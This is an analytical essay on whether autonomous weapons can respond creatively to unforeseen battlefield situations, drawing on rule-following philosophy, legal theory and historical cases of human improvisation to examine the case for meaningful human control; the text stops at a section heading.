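# Can Autonomous Systems Act Creatively Beyond Codified Rules? Unforeseen Situations and Meaningful Human Control of Weapons

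## What does it mean to act beyond the rules, and why does it matter for weapons?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have argued since the early 2010s about how much control people must keep over such weapons. One common argument is that battles produce situations nobody foresaw, and that people can find new and fitting responses to them, while machines can only follow the rules people gave them. Whether machines are limited in this way, and what either answer implies for the control of weapons, depends first on what it means to act beyond a rule.

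The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, describes how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes if the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of target. The person who activated it therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Such weapons do not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC's examples include mines, which it considers unsophisticated, the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles, and certain loitering munitions, which are drones that search for a target from the air before attacking.

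Most autonomous weapons in service attack missiles, radars or warships, usually where there are no civilians and an operator can call off the attack. The ICRC sees these limits loosening. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Ukraine has documented these as the first civilian deaths from such a drone, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays reporting by *The New York Times*.

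Anyone who uses such a weapon in war must obey international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Its principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage anticipated. No formula exists for that comparison. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) explains that the accepted standard is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack. The duty of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. Forces must also follow rules of engagement, their own military's orders on when and how they may use force, which are often stricter than the law.

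A codified rule is an instruction, written in advance, that says what to do when stated conditions hold. An autonomous weapon's permission to fire is a clear example: if an object matches the profile and lies inside the permitted area, strike it. A weapon can use machine learning, in which behaviour comes from training on data rather than hand-written rules, to recognise targets and still follow a fixed instruction to strike them. Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions Lords told* reports that Laura Nolan, a software engineer and member of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, told the House of Lords that the learning components in current weapons typically sense the surroundings or the target, while people still have to "script out" what the weapon does in which context.

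### The armoured-vehicle case

In a hypothetical case, a commander clears a loitering munition to strike armoured vehicles in a marked area for two hours. Within that area and time, the munition encounters an armoured vehicle that villagers have taken to carry their wounded. The vehicle fits the target profile. The munition could strike, hold off and ask its operator, or do something that no instruction mentions, such as flying low over the vehicle as a warning.

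Invented cases are an accepted tool in this field. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) collects invented scenarios involving lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, so that governments can test their doctrine and rules of engagement against concrete situations. The compendium gives no legal answers. A scenario can show which part of an argument its conclusion depends on, but not how often such situations occur.

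According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the UN expert group on these weapons said in September 2026 that a weapon still counts as autonomous when people set only a class of targets and the system itself determines which objects in that class to attack. So the munition chooses this particular vehicle, even though the commander has already chosen the kind of target, the place and the time.

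The legal categories also fit this case awkwardly. Some objects, such as warships, are military objectives by nature. Others, such as a house that soldiers have occupied, become military objectives through their purpose or use, and the ICRC warns that this second group depends on "nuanced, context-dependent cues ill-suited to generalized target profiles". In this case, the vehicle was built for fighting, so it is the sort of object for which target profiles are supposed to be reliable. It has instead taken on a civilian use, but its shape and engine heat have not changed.

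The commander could have made the weapon less likely to encounter the villagers' vehicle by setting a shorter time window or a smaller area. The ICRC holds that users must account for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike, and that they can do so only under tight limits on the weapon and its surroundings. But this duty covers only what can be foreseen, and the case stipulates that nobody foresaw this encounter. An unforeseen situation here means one that the people who wrote the rules or built the system did not anticipate, even if it is an ordinary one.

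### How a situation outruns a rule

Rules do not cover every situation. Suppose a munition's instructions deal only with vehicles, and it finds a crew standing beside theirs and waving a white sheet. The law protects people who surrender, but the munition's instructions do not cover them. The law has gaps too, which its drafters addressed with the Martens Clause. This treaty provision keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no agreement covers. A person can reason from the clause, but it does not give a machine a condition to check.

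In other situations a rule is clearly relevant, but it is unclear what its terms cover. For example, an instruction about armoured vehicles may not specify whether a tractor counts as one if a farmer has welded steel plates to it. The person who wrote the instruction may never have decided this, so reading the words more closely will not answer the question.

The villagers' vehicle is a harder problem because the rule clearly applies but leads to a plainly wrong result, which its author would reject on seeing the wounded inside. This is the most dangerous of these failures for an automatic weapon. Designers can program a machine to stop when no instruction applies or when its confidence in a match is low, but neither safeguard helps here because an instruction applies and the match is good. Nothing in the rule marks the case as an exception, so recognizing it requires outside knowledge of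 what ambulances are for, why people would ride on the outside of a troop carrier, and what the commander was trying to achieve.

For the same reason, the second option in the case, to stop and ask, is harder than it looks. It requires no originality, and an army can write it down as a rule. But a munition that asked about every armoured vehicle would hardly be autonomous, and one that asked only about doubtful vehicles would first have to identify this one as doubtful. Asking also requires a working radio link, which jamming may block.

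### What counts as creative

The third option, the low pass, is the one that people would call creative. In *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, writes that a creative person produces thoughts or objects that are "new, surprising, and valuable". For the use of force, it is enough to define a creative response as one that is both new and fitting. Novelty alone is not enough, since even a random number generator can produce it. A low pass over the vehicle might make the driver stop and the passengers show themselves, but it might also panic the driver into a ditch. If the original crew had still been in the vehicle, it might have given them a chance to shoot the munition down.

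Boden distinguishes ideas that are new in history from ideas that are new to the mind that has them. Only the second kind matters on a battlefield. If a munition comes up with a warning pass without being instructed to make one, it makes no difference to the villagers whether some pilot thought of it decades ago.

Boden then distinguishes three ways of being creative, and military history offers an instance of each. (The instances are not hers.)

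- **Combining known ideas** in an unfamiliar way. Soldiers in recent wars have hung grenades under hobby drones. Both objects were familiar, and the pairing made a cheap bomber.
- **Exploring a set of possibilities** that already exists. Boden compares this to turning off the motorway onto a small road which was on the map all along. In September 1950 American-led forces landed at Inchon in Korea, a port whose huge tides made it look unsuitable. Landing troops from the sea was an established method, and the planners found a place for it that their opponents had largely discounted.
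- **Changing the set itself**, which Boden calls transformation. Here the map changes, and ideas become thinkable that the old way of thinking ruled out. For centuries a battle between fleets meant ships within sight of each other's guns. In the Coral Sea in May 1942 aircraft carriers fought a battle in which the opposing ships never saw each other.

The last two differ in their relation to generative rules, the principles that define a style of thought, as the rules of chess define the possible games. University of Sussex lecture notes on *Generative Creativity* quote an earlier statement of the theory, in which Boden calls an idea "merely novel" if the same rules that produce familiar ideas could also produce it, and genuinely original if they could not. Going beyond the rules can therefore mean doing something the generative rules could not produce or departing from instructions, and the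 debate about weapons often confuses the two. A chess player who finds an astonishing move stays within the rules of chess. A munition that makes a low pass may likewise do only what its software allows with its wings and engine, yet depart from its commander's instructions.

For weapons, the distinction between inventing means and recognising misfit matters more than Boden's. A system invents means when it finds a new way to reach a goal that someone else has set, and recognises misfit when it detects that a rule or goal no longer suits the situation. Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, proposes three rules for military robots, one of which calls for inventing means: a warbot should understand its commander's intentions "and work creatively to achieve them" (reproduced in Salisbury, 2021, *Warbots*). Salisbury reads the rule as also requiring the machine to check that it is still acting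 as the commander wishes, which already calls for some ability to recognise misfit.

A system can have one of these abilities without the other. A munition that devised a clever route under the tree line to reach the villagers' vehicle would be inventive, but the result would be a disaster. If it instead detected the bandages and stretchers and flew on, it would do most of what anyone could ask of it without inventing anything. In this case, at least, creativity in the ordinary sense is less necessary than the ability to recognize a reason not to attack.

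### The central argument and its rival

With these terms in place, the argument for human control can be set out step by step.

1. War brings situations that nobody who wrote the rules or built the weapon foresaw.
2. In some of these situations the rules fail: they are silent, unclear or plainly wrong.
3. People can respond well to such situations, with something new and fitting.
4. Machines cannot.
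5. So people must keep control over the use of force.

Human Rights Watch made nearly the whole case in 2016, when it argued that a programmer could not account in advance for the "infinite number of unforeseeable contingencies" in a deployment, whereas people can understand unforeseen behaviour because they can identify with other human beings. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) traces a closely related scholarly argument to Asaro and Sharkey, that autonomous weapons do not adapt when morally relevant features of their surroundings change. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), discussing the policing of protests, Human Rights Watch wrote that autonomous weapons could not be "pre-programmed or trained to address every situation". The words "or trained" extend the argument to learned systems, but nobody trains a soldier for every situation either. The argument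 therefore depends on the stronger claim that people apply what they have learned to new cases and that machines do not, or do so much worse.

Critics mainly dispute the third and fourth premises. Heller (2023) replies to the third that the clear-sighted, rational soldier of these arguments is an idealisation, and that fear, bias and exhaustion distort human decisions most in combat. On the fourth, Salisbury (2021) held that transformational creativity was "entirely beyond AI", but her evidence was the single-purpose programs of the time, such as a chess player that would be useless at Go. Boden had already taken the opposite view in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), where she wrote that AI can model all three kinds of creativity and that whether a computer is "really" creative is a philosophical question without a clear answer. A commander can leave that question open, because only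 the munition's behaviour matters for the villagers.

Even if all four premises are true, they are not enough to establish the conclusion. A gun that defends a warship against missiles on the open sea may hardly ever meet a situation its designers did not foresee, so the argument applies far less to it than to a munition searching for targets in a populated area. The argument also assumes that the person in control will learn of the unforeseen situation in time to act. If the fourth premise is false, this argument for human control fails, but objections based on dignity and accountability would be unaffected.

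The opposite worry is that if a machine can depart from its rules, nobody can foresee what it will do. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and it singles out machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after activation. Draft text in the UN negotiations would also forbid the use of autonomous weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". In a working paper of August 2026, the ICRC treats that wording as putting the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

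The two complaints are compatible, and Human Rights Watch makes both. It faults machines for being unable to handle the unforeseen, and it lists predictability among the requirements for human control. But the complaints favor different designs. Greater freedom to depart from instructions might save the villagers, but it might also lead a munition to attack a bus that no instruction named because it had inferred that fighters were inside. It therefore matters which departures a weapon can make. A weapon that can go beyond its orders only by withholding force is far less alarming than one that can also select new targets, although an enemy who learned what makes it hold back could exploit even that restraint.

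Both lines of thought lead to the demand for meaningful human control, the requirement that people keep more than nominal control over the use of force. Its exact content is disputed. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for diplomats at the UN talks in Geneva, derives the requirement from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control. The second premise is the more demanding in the armoured-vehicle case. An operator who sees only the words "armoured vehicle" and a button, with no information about the people on board, is no more able than the munition to detect that the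 order no longer fits.

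## Can any set of rules cover every case?

The argument for human control depends on its second premise, that rules fail in some of the situations war produces. Philosophers and lawyers have defended three different claims that might support it. One is that a rule alone never determines how to apply it, even in arithmetic. Another is that rules leave gaps because the people who write them cannot foresee every case. The oldest is that a rule can be clear about a case and still give the wrong result. These claims have different consequences for machines, though they are easy to confuse.

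### The pupil and the plus sign

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a pupil who has learned to write out number series. Given the order "+2", he writes the even numbers, and his teacher has tested him up to 1000. Asked to continue past 1000, he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, he replies that he went on in the same way. She cannot correct him by pointing to the old examples, since they all stop at 1000 and fit his understanding of the order as well as hers. It also doesn't help for her to insist that she meant 1002. She would have said 1002 if anyone had asked, but she did not think of that step when she gave the order, let alone the infinitely many others, such as the step from 100034 to 100036.

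The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into a sharper puzzle in 1982, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out in detail. Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
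- x quus y = 5, in every other case

Since 68 is not less than 57, 68 quus 57 is 5. All her earlier sums fit both functions (12 + 10 is 22 either way), so her past answers cannot show which one she meant. The sceptic accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125 and that her memory is sound. He asks what fact about her made "+" stand for addition. She might recall an instruction, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting the combined heap. But perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which matches counting only for small heaps. Any further rule she offers to interpret the last one can be reinterpreted in the same way.

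A natural answer is that she means addition because she is disposed to give sums, much as a glass is disposed to break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reviews three objections to this. First, human dispositions are finite, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for numbers too large for anyone to handle. Second, people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if dispositions fix meaning, that person means something other than addition by "plus" and 28 is correct. Third, the meaning of "plus" should settle what she ought to answer, but a disposition only concerns what she will answer.

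In reply to the first objection, Simon Blackburn argued that a glass on Earth is also disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though it will never get there, so perhaps people are likewise disposed to give sums of numbers they will never reach. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could make the journey unchanged, while a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe, and we can't learn anything about her from what such a brain would do. David Lewis argued that people more plausibly mean addition than quus because addition is the more natural function. If his argument works for people, it works for a calculator too, because naturalness is a property of the function, not of whoever computes it.

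Kripke's answer, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up the search for a fact about the individual. Other people may say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her errors look like ordinary slips. This answer draws on Wittgenstein's remark that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. John McDowell thinks the puzzle rests on the mistaken assumption that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. Wittgenstein wrote that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, objects that McDowell credits the pupil with grasping a rule he is still learning. She thinks the ability to go on from what one did before is more basic than any grasp of rules, and helps to explain it.

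None of these answers gives people an obvious advantage over machines. Wittgenstein noted that a machine's future steps are already contained in it only when the machine is a symbol, such as a drawing of its parts, because real parts bend, break and melt. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011), a chapter in a book on Kripke edited by Alan Berger, develops this point by arguing that one can call an output a malfunction only after deciding which function the machine computes. A calculator that prints 5 for 68 + 57 could be a broken adder or a working quus machine. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) goes further and argues that no physical thing can follow a logical or mathematical rule through its physical properties alone. Brains are physical too, so this would set people apart from machines only if something non-physical in people enabled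 them to follow rules.

The communal answer looks like a more promising way to separate people from machines. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can match the pattern of addition without following the rule, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) describes a similar asymmetry: an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, while a language model under test faces only a benchmark, which the paper calls a frozen record of judgements. But this is a difference in how people treat the two, and people could treat a machine differently. Engineers can correct a weapon after every mission, and a soldier alone at night also has nobody to correct him until afterwards. Whether the munition really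 follows a rule, like whether a computer is "really" creative, makes no difference to the villagers, who are affected only by what it does.

The puzzle has a parallel in practice. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct would at best learn "something closely resembling" the ban on targeting civilians, and that nobody could be sure it had learned the right rule. In a simple illustration from Barman and colleagues, language models added numbers almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The researchers examined six remedies from the literature. Many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but none removed the collapse.

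Kripke's argument does not support the conclusion Barman and colleagues draw from it, that a model should not be expected to learn a rule from finite use. Children also learn to add from a finite number of sums, and the sceptic could ask the same question about a model that never made an error. The collapse comes from how certain systems learn, and a hand-written adding program does not suffer from it. People rarely continue a series as Wittgenstein's pupil does, because they resemble one another in training and inclination. The philosophical puzzle does not settle whether a given machine resembles them closely enough, so engineers have to test it.

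### Vehicles in the park

A more modest claim is that rules settle ordinary cases but leave gaps. The standard example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), who imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. The rule plainly excludes a car, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart wrote that general words have "a core of settled meaning" surrounded by "a penumbra of debatable cases". In the penumbra, a judge cannot get the answer from the rule alone and has to consider what the law ought to be.

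*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) separates two problems that lawyers often confuse. The first is ordinary vagueness, which drafters can see in advance and reduce with better wording. Anyone who drafts a rule requiring headlights after dark knows that it will be unclear at dusk. The second is "open texture", a term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. It is the possibility, which no drafting can remove, that even a precise word will become unclear when something unexpected turns up. J. L. Austin's example was a goldfinch that passes every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes.

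Some legal terms have hardly any core of settled meaning. Schauer gives the example of a child's "best interests", and Schieman finds a military one in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians in operations at sea or in the air. How strict this rule is depends on how one reads "reasonable", and on a lax reading it forbids very little.

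In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why rule-makers cannot write rules that cover every case. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and their aims are partly unsettled. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet has probably never weighed that quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. However much they learned about the toy, they would still have to decide which matters more. The same is true of the farmer's armour-plated tractor.

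In one sense, though, a set of rules can easily cover every case if it ends with an instruction to hold fire in all other cases. The laws of war contain a partial default of this kind. When in doubt, an attacker must presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not in military use. This presumption does not help the villagers, since an armoured vehicle is not normally a civilian object.

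A default can also do harm. Holding fire is usually safe for a munition searching a valley, but a ship could sink if its guns hold fire when a missile is incoming. A default also does not help when another instruction seems to apply, as with the villagers' vehicle.

Gaps in the rules therefore do not by themselves distinguish people from machines. A soldier and a munition can both meet a case that their instructions do not settle, and both can fall back on a default. They differ in this respect only if the soldier, unlike the munition, can do better than the default, for instance by working out the order's purpose.

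Lon Fuller, who replied to Hart in the same journal, thought that readers always consider a rule's purpose, even in cases that look easy. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Fuller argued that nobody can tell whether Hart's ban on vehicles in the park covers the truck without asking what the ban is for. Cars seem to be an easy case only because the ban would exclude them whether its aim was quiet or pedestrian safety.

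Fuller's other example concerns a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man, waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, has nodded off sitting upright. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but a policeman arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the first man slept, but Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second and released the first would really be unfaithful to the law.

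Schauer draws a different conclusion from these examples than Fuller did. In the truck case, he argues, "our language does not fail us but our law does". The truck is a good example because it is a vehicle, and nobody would have thought the ban applied if the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead. The rule's words clearly cover the truck, but the result seems silly.

On Fuller's account, the commander's order does not cover the villagers' vehicle, because the order was meant to deprive the enemy of fighting vehicles and this is no longer one. On Schauer's account, the order covers the vehicle but gives the wrong result. Schauer's description fits the munition better, since its target profile encodes the words "armoured vehicle" and the villagers' vehicle matches that profile.

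### When the rule is clear and wrong

Aristotle described this failure in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that laws have to be general, but that on some subjects no general statement is correct in every case. The lawmaker knows this and legislates for the usual case. Aristotle attributed the resulting error to the nature of human affairs, not to the law or the lawmaker. When an exception arises, someone should correct the law by deciding as the lawmaker would have decided if present. Aristotle called this correction equity, and compared it to the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of the stone. In the *Rhetoric* he gave the example of a man who strikes someone while wearing a ring, where the law punishes wounding with an iron instrument. The man has broken the letter of the law, but it would be equitable to find him not guilty.

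Courts have sometimes corrected laws in this way. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case that Schauer discusses, Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather and stood to inherit under his grandfather's will. The majority and the dissent agreed that the statute, read literally, gave him the property, but the majority refused to let him have it.

Equity, as Aristotle described it, corrects particular laws. McDowell's "Virtue and Reason" (1979) makes a stronger claim, now known as anti-codifiability: no list of rules can fully capture sound moral judgement. If a kind and thoughtful person tried to write down everything that kindness requires, McDowell argues, she would still meet cases in which applying her code mechanically struck her as wrong, however subtle the code. She need not have changed her mind, because no universal formula could have captured her view in the first place.

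McDowell argues that a person's judgements can be consistent without a formula behind them, even one she cannot state. He uses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is taught to keep adding 2. Even in this simple case, no formula guarantees the next step, because people can take any formula in more than one way. Consistency must therefore rest on something else, such as shared training and a shared sense of what counts as the same.

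This reply removes an objection to anti-codifiability, but it does not show that every moral code will fail. McDowell supports that claim by appealing to the reader's experience of trying to write one. The reply also creates a difficulty for anyone who uses the thesis against machines, as some philosophers of war have done. If people can be consistent without a formula, it is hard to see why a trained system could not do the same.

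Jonathan Dancy, who defended moral particularism in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), holds that moral judgement does not depend on principles. His main argument is that whether something counts as a reason depends on the circumstances. If I borrow a book from a friend, that is normally a reason to return it to him. But if I then learn that he stole it from the library, Dancy says, I no longer have any reason to return it to him. The original reason has disappeared rather than been outweighed by a stronger one. A principle such as "always give some weight to returning what you borrow" would then be false.

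The armoured-vehicle case has the same structure. Armour is normally a reason to treat a vehicle as a target, but here it is protecting wounded people, so it is no reason to attack. The commander could add an exception for vehicles that carry wounded, but a tank that is still firing remains a target even if its gunner is wounded. The exception would therefore need its own exception, which might need another.

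Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that principles can allow for reasons that change from case to case, because a principle can state the conditions under which something counts as a reason. It might say, for example, that an action's giving pleasure is a reason to do it unless the pleasure is sadistic. When nobody can yet list the exceptions, a principle can include a general reservation, such as that breaking a promise is wrong unless some other feature of the situation explains why it is not. They argue that the relevant features must be limited in number, since otherwise no human could master them and practical wisdom would be impossible. People could therefore replace the reservation with a list in time.

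This is a good answer to Dancy, but it is less useful to a weapons designer. A principle with an open reservation is still a principle, but it is not a codified rule that a machine can check, because applying the reservation requires judgement. Even a complete list would contain terms like "sadistic" or "carrying wounded", and something would still have to recognise what they describe. The munition's inability to recognise an ambulance is a greater danger to the villagers than the lack of a principle about ambulances.

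Anti-codifiability does not by itself separate people from learned systems, because these systems do not act only on codified rules about their subject. A program that recognises cats carries out exact arithmetic at every step, but its programmers never wrote down, and could not write down, the conditions for being a cat. Alan Turing had already distinguished in 1950 between rules of conduct and the laws of behaviour that govern a body. Anti-codifiability leaves open whether a learned system has the sensitivity that McDowell ascribes to a kind person, because the thesis concerns what a list of rules can capture, and many machines no longer run on such a list.

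Even someone who sees that a clear rule is wrong may not always be right to depart from it. Schauer argues that people must sometimes accept a bad result to keep judges, officials or police officers from rewriting rules as they see fit. Those who look for exceptions will also make some by mistake. The best legal system may therefore be one in which individual judges do not always seek the best outcome in the case before them. His argument is about who should have power, and it applies to a clever machine at least as well as to a clever official.

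Suppose that 1,000 vehicles match a munition's target profile and that 10 of them are carrying wounded. A munition that keeps strictly to its rule strikes all 10. One that can hold back when it judges that the rule does not fit spares 8 of the 10, but also wrongly spares 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50 vehicles. Many commanders would accept that exchange, though not in every battle. Now suppose that the munition can also add targets that the rule leaves out, and makes the same 5 per cent error among 1,000 civilian cars. It attacks 50 of them. Schauer's case for rigid rules is very strong against letting a munition add targets and much weaker against letting it hold back.

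The danger that an enemy will exploit such restraint has already shaped real orders. Schieman reports that rules of engagement in counter-insurgency campaigns have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that seemed to be giving medical care, partly because fighters had used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. The people who wrote those rules had foreseen the bad result and accepted it. The commander in the armoured-vehicle case did not foresee such a result, but he could have foreseen that some exception would arise and decided in advance whether the munition, an operator or nobody would have the authority to act on it.

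## How do people act when the rules run out?

If rules sometimes fail in war, the argument for human control depends on people handling those failures better than machines do. Its defenders can point to famous cases in which someone responded well to a situation that instructions covered badly or not at all. These cases prove that people can improvise successfully, but they are weak evidence of how often, because people seldom retell the improvisations that failed, and some well-documented disasters involved trained people with excellent equipment.

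### An escape fire, a false alarm and a surrender

On 5 August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote country, landed near a forest fire at Mann Gulch in Montana, where a fire guard joined them. They were heading down the gulch when their foreman, Wagner Dodge, saw that the fire had crossed ahead of them and was burning uphill through dry grass. They turned back towards the ridge, but the fire was faster. Dodge told the men to drop their tools. Then he set fire to the grass in front of him, lay down in the ashes and called the others to join him, but nobody did. The main fire passed around him because the grass where he lay had already burned. Two of the others escaped through a gap in the rocks near the top, and the remaining thirteen died.

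Dodge said afterwards that nobody had taught him to escape a fire by burning grass, though people on the American plains had done it long before. The idea was simple, since every firefighter knows that burned ground cannot burn again, but the others apparently did not think of using that fact while running for their lives.

In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, the organisational theorist Weick (1993) reanalysed the disaster and asked why the crew did not follow Dodge. Psych Safety's summary of the article gives his answer. The men expected a "10:00 fire", one they could surround by ten the next morning, and they kept interpreting what they saw that way until it was too late. Dodge had also sent them ahead for a time under his second in command, so nobody was at the rear to repeat orders. The order to drop their tools then took away what made them firefighters. When Dodge lit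 a second fire and told them to get into it, they thought he had "gone nuts".

A good improvisation can look like a breakdown to everyone else. Weick's article lists four things that make a group resilient: improvisation, members' ability to keep the whole crew's roles in mind when the group falls apart, doubt about what they think they know, and respect for one another. Dodge's idea saved only Dodge because his crew had no reason to trust it. A commander who saw a munition do something no instruction covered would have the same difficulty telling whether it had found a solution or malfunctioned.

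Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when a satellite warning system signalled the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. His job was to pass warnings of an attack up the chain of command, but he reported a malfunction instead. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and other operators had detected nothing. Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov's skill was in recognising that the details did not fit a nuclear attack. He did not invent a new response, since any duty officer could have reported a malfunction.

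Petrov later said he had put the odds at about even, so the good outcome does not show that his method was reliable. Others would have decided whether to retaliate, and nobody knows what they would have done. Petrov was also unusual in having an engineer's knowledge of the system, and he believed that colleagues with purely military training would have passed the warning on. If he was right, the case supports having an officer like him on duty much more strongly than it supports having just any human there.

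The third case involved both recognition and invention. On 9 May 2023, a drone company of Ukraine's 92nd Separate Mechanised Brigade spotted a Russian soldier near Bakhmut who was asking it not to bomb him (Romanenko, 2023, *Occupier surrenders to Ukrainian drone near Bakhmut*). The operators were about to open fire when he threw his gun aside, according to CNN's *Ukrainians were ‘ready to eliminate’ Russian soldier before dramatic surrender, commander says* (McCluskey, Dean and Voitovych). In Fakty's *We are like hamsters in a maze* (2023), the soldier, whose surname was Anitin, says he then came out of hiding to test whether the drone would hold its fire, and it dropped nothing.

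A quadcopter cannot take a prisoner, so the operators used it to drop Anitin a note with instructions to surrender and follow the drone. International Business Times reports that he made a pleading motion, offered to tear the insignia from his shoulder, and came under fire from his own side as he fled, following the drone. When he reached a Ukrainian position, he knelt and took off his helmet and flak jacket.

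This may not have been the first surrender to a drone, although the Ukrainian commander called it "probably an unprecedented case" in CNN's report. Forces News' *Drone captures incredible moment Russian soldier 'surrenders' to Ukrainian forces* mentions footage from the previous year in which a Wagner Group mercenary appears to surrender to one. Ukraine had also run a surrender hotline since September 2022, so its forces already wanted prisoners and had thought about how to get them. The operators found a way to carry out that existing aim. They also acted within the law, which forbids attacks on anyone who has clearly surrendered. But the law does not explain how a drone should accept a surrender, so the operators and the soldier had to work that out with gestures and a piece of paper.

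### What experts draw on

Dodge had no time to list his options and compare them, and experienced people rarely make such comparisons in emergencies. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. The commanders had compared two or more options in fewer than 12 per cent of the 156 decisions examined. In more than 80 per cent, they had recognised the situation as a familiar type and done what usually works.

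In Klein's model of recognition-primed decision-making, experts who recognise a situation know what to aim for, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what to do. If the obvious action looks doubtful, they run through it in their heads and fix whatever would go wrong. They consider another action only if they can't fix the first one, and they take the first that works instead of searching for the best.

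The expectations matter most when a situation is not what it seems. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire in a small house. The water had little effect, the living room was hotter than a kitchen fire should have made it, and everything was strangely quiet. He felt something was wrong and ordered his men out. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in a basement he had not known about. He could not explain his order at the time, but only someone who knew how kitchen fires normally behave would have noticed that this one was unusual. Petrov's doubt about an attack with five missiles rested on the same sort of knowledge.

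If experts improvise by drawing on familiar patterns, they should do worse as situations become less familiar. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, agreed that expert intuition can be trusted only if the surroundings are regular enough to learn from and the person has had long practice with good feedback. Confidence is a poor guide, since people can be very sure of their intuitions even when neither condition is met.

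War meets these requirements only in part. A soldier quickly finds out whether a repair worked or a route was safe. A pilot who bombs the wrong house may never find out, and without that feedback years of service will not necessarily make him better at telling civilians from fighters. But a situation the rules did not foresee may be more familiar to some people than to others. The people who wrote the munition's instructions did not think of the villagers' armoured vehicle, but a driver who has evacuated casualties in whatever vehicle was available might recognise the situation at once.

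Experience is of little use without time, information and authority. Petrov had a few minutes to think and knew what other operators had seen. The drone crew watched Anitin through a camera, out of his range, so they could hold fire without risking their own lives. The fire commanders could order their crews in or out. Dodge had formal authority, but his men stopped following him when they no longer believed in his plan.

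Many armies try to grant such authority in advance through mission command, in which commanders state the purpose of an order and leave the method to subordinates. Mission command treats a plan as a resource for people to use as they go, as the anthropologist Lucy Suchman does. It works only if subordinates know the purpose well enough to recognise when the method no longer serves it.

### The Vincennes and the Black Hawks

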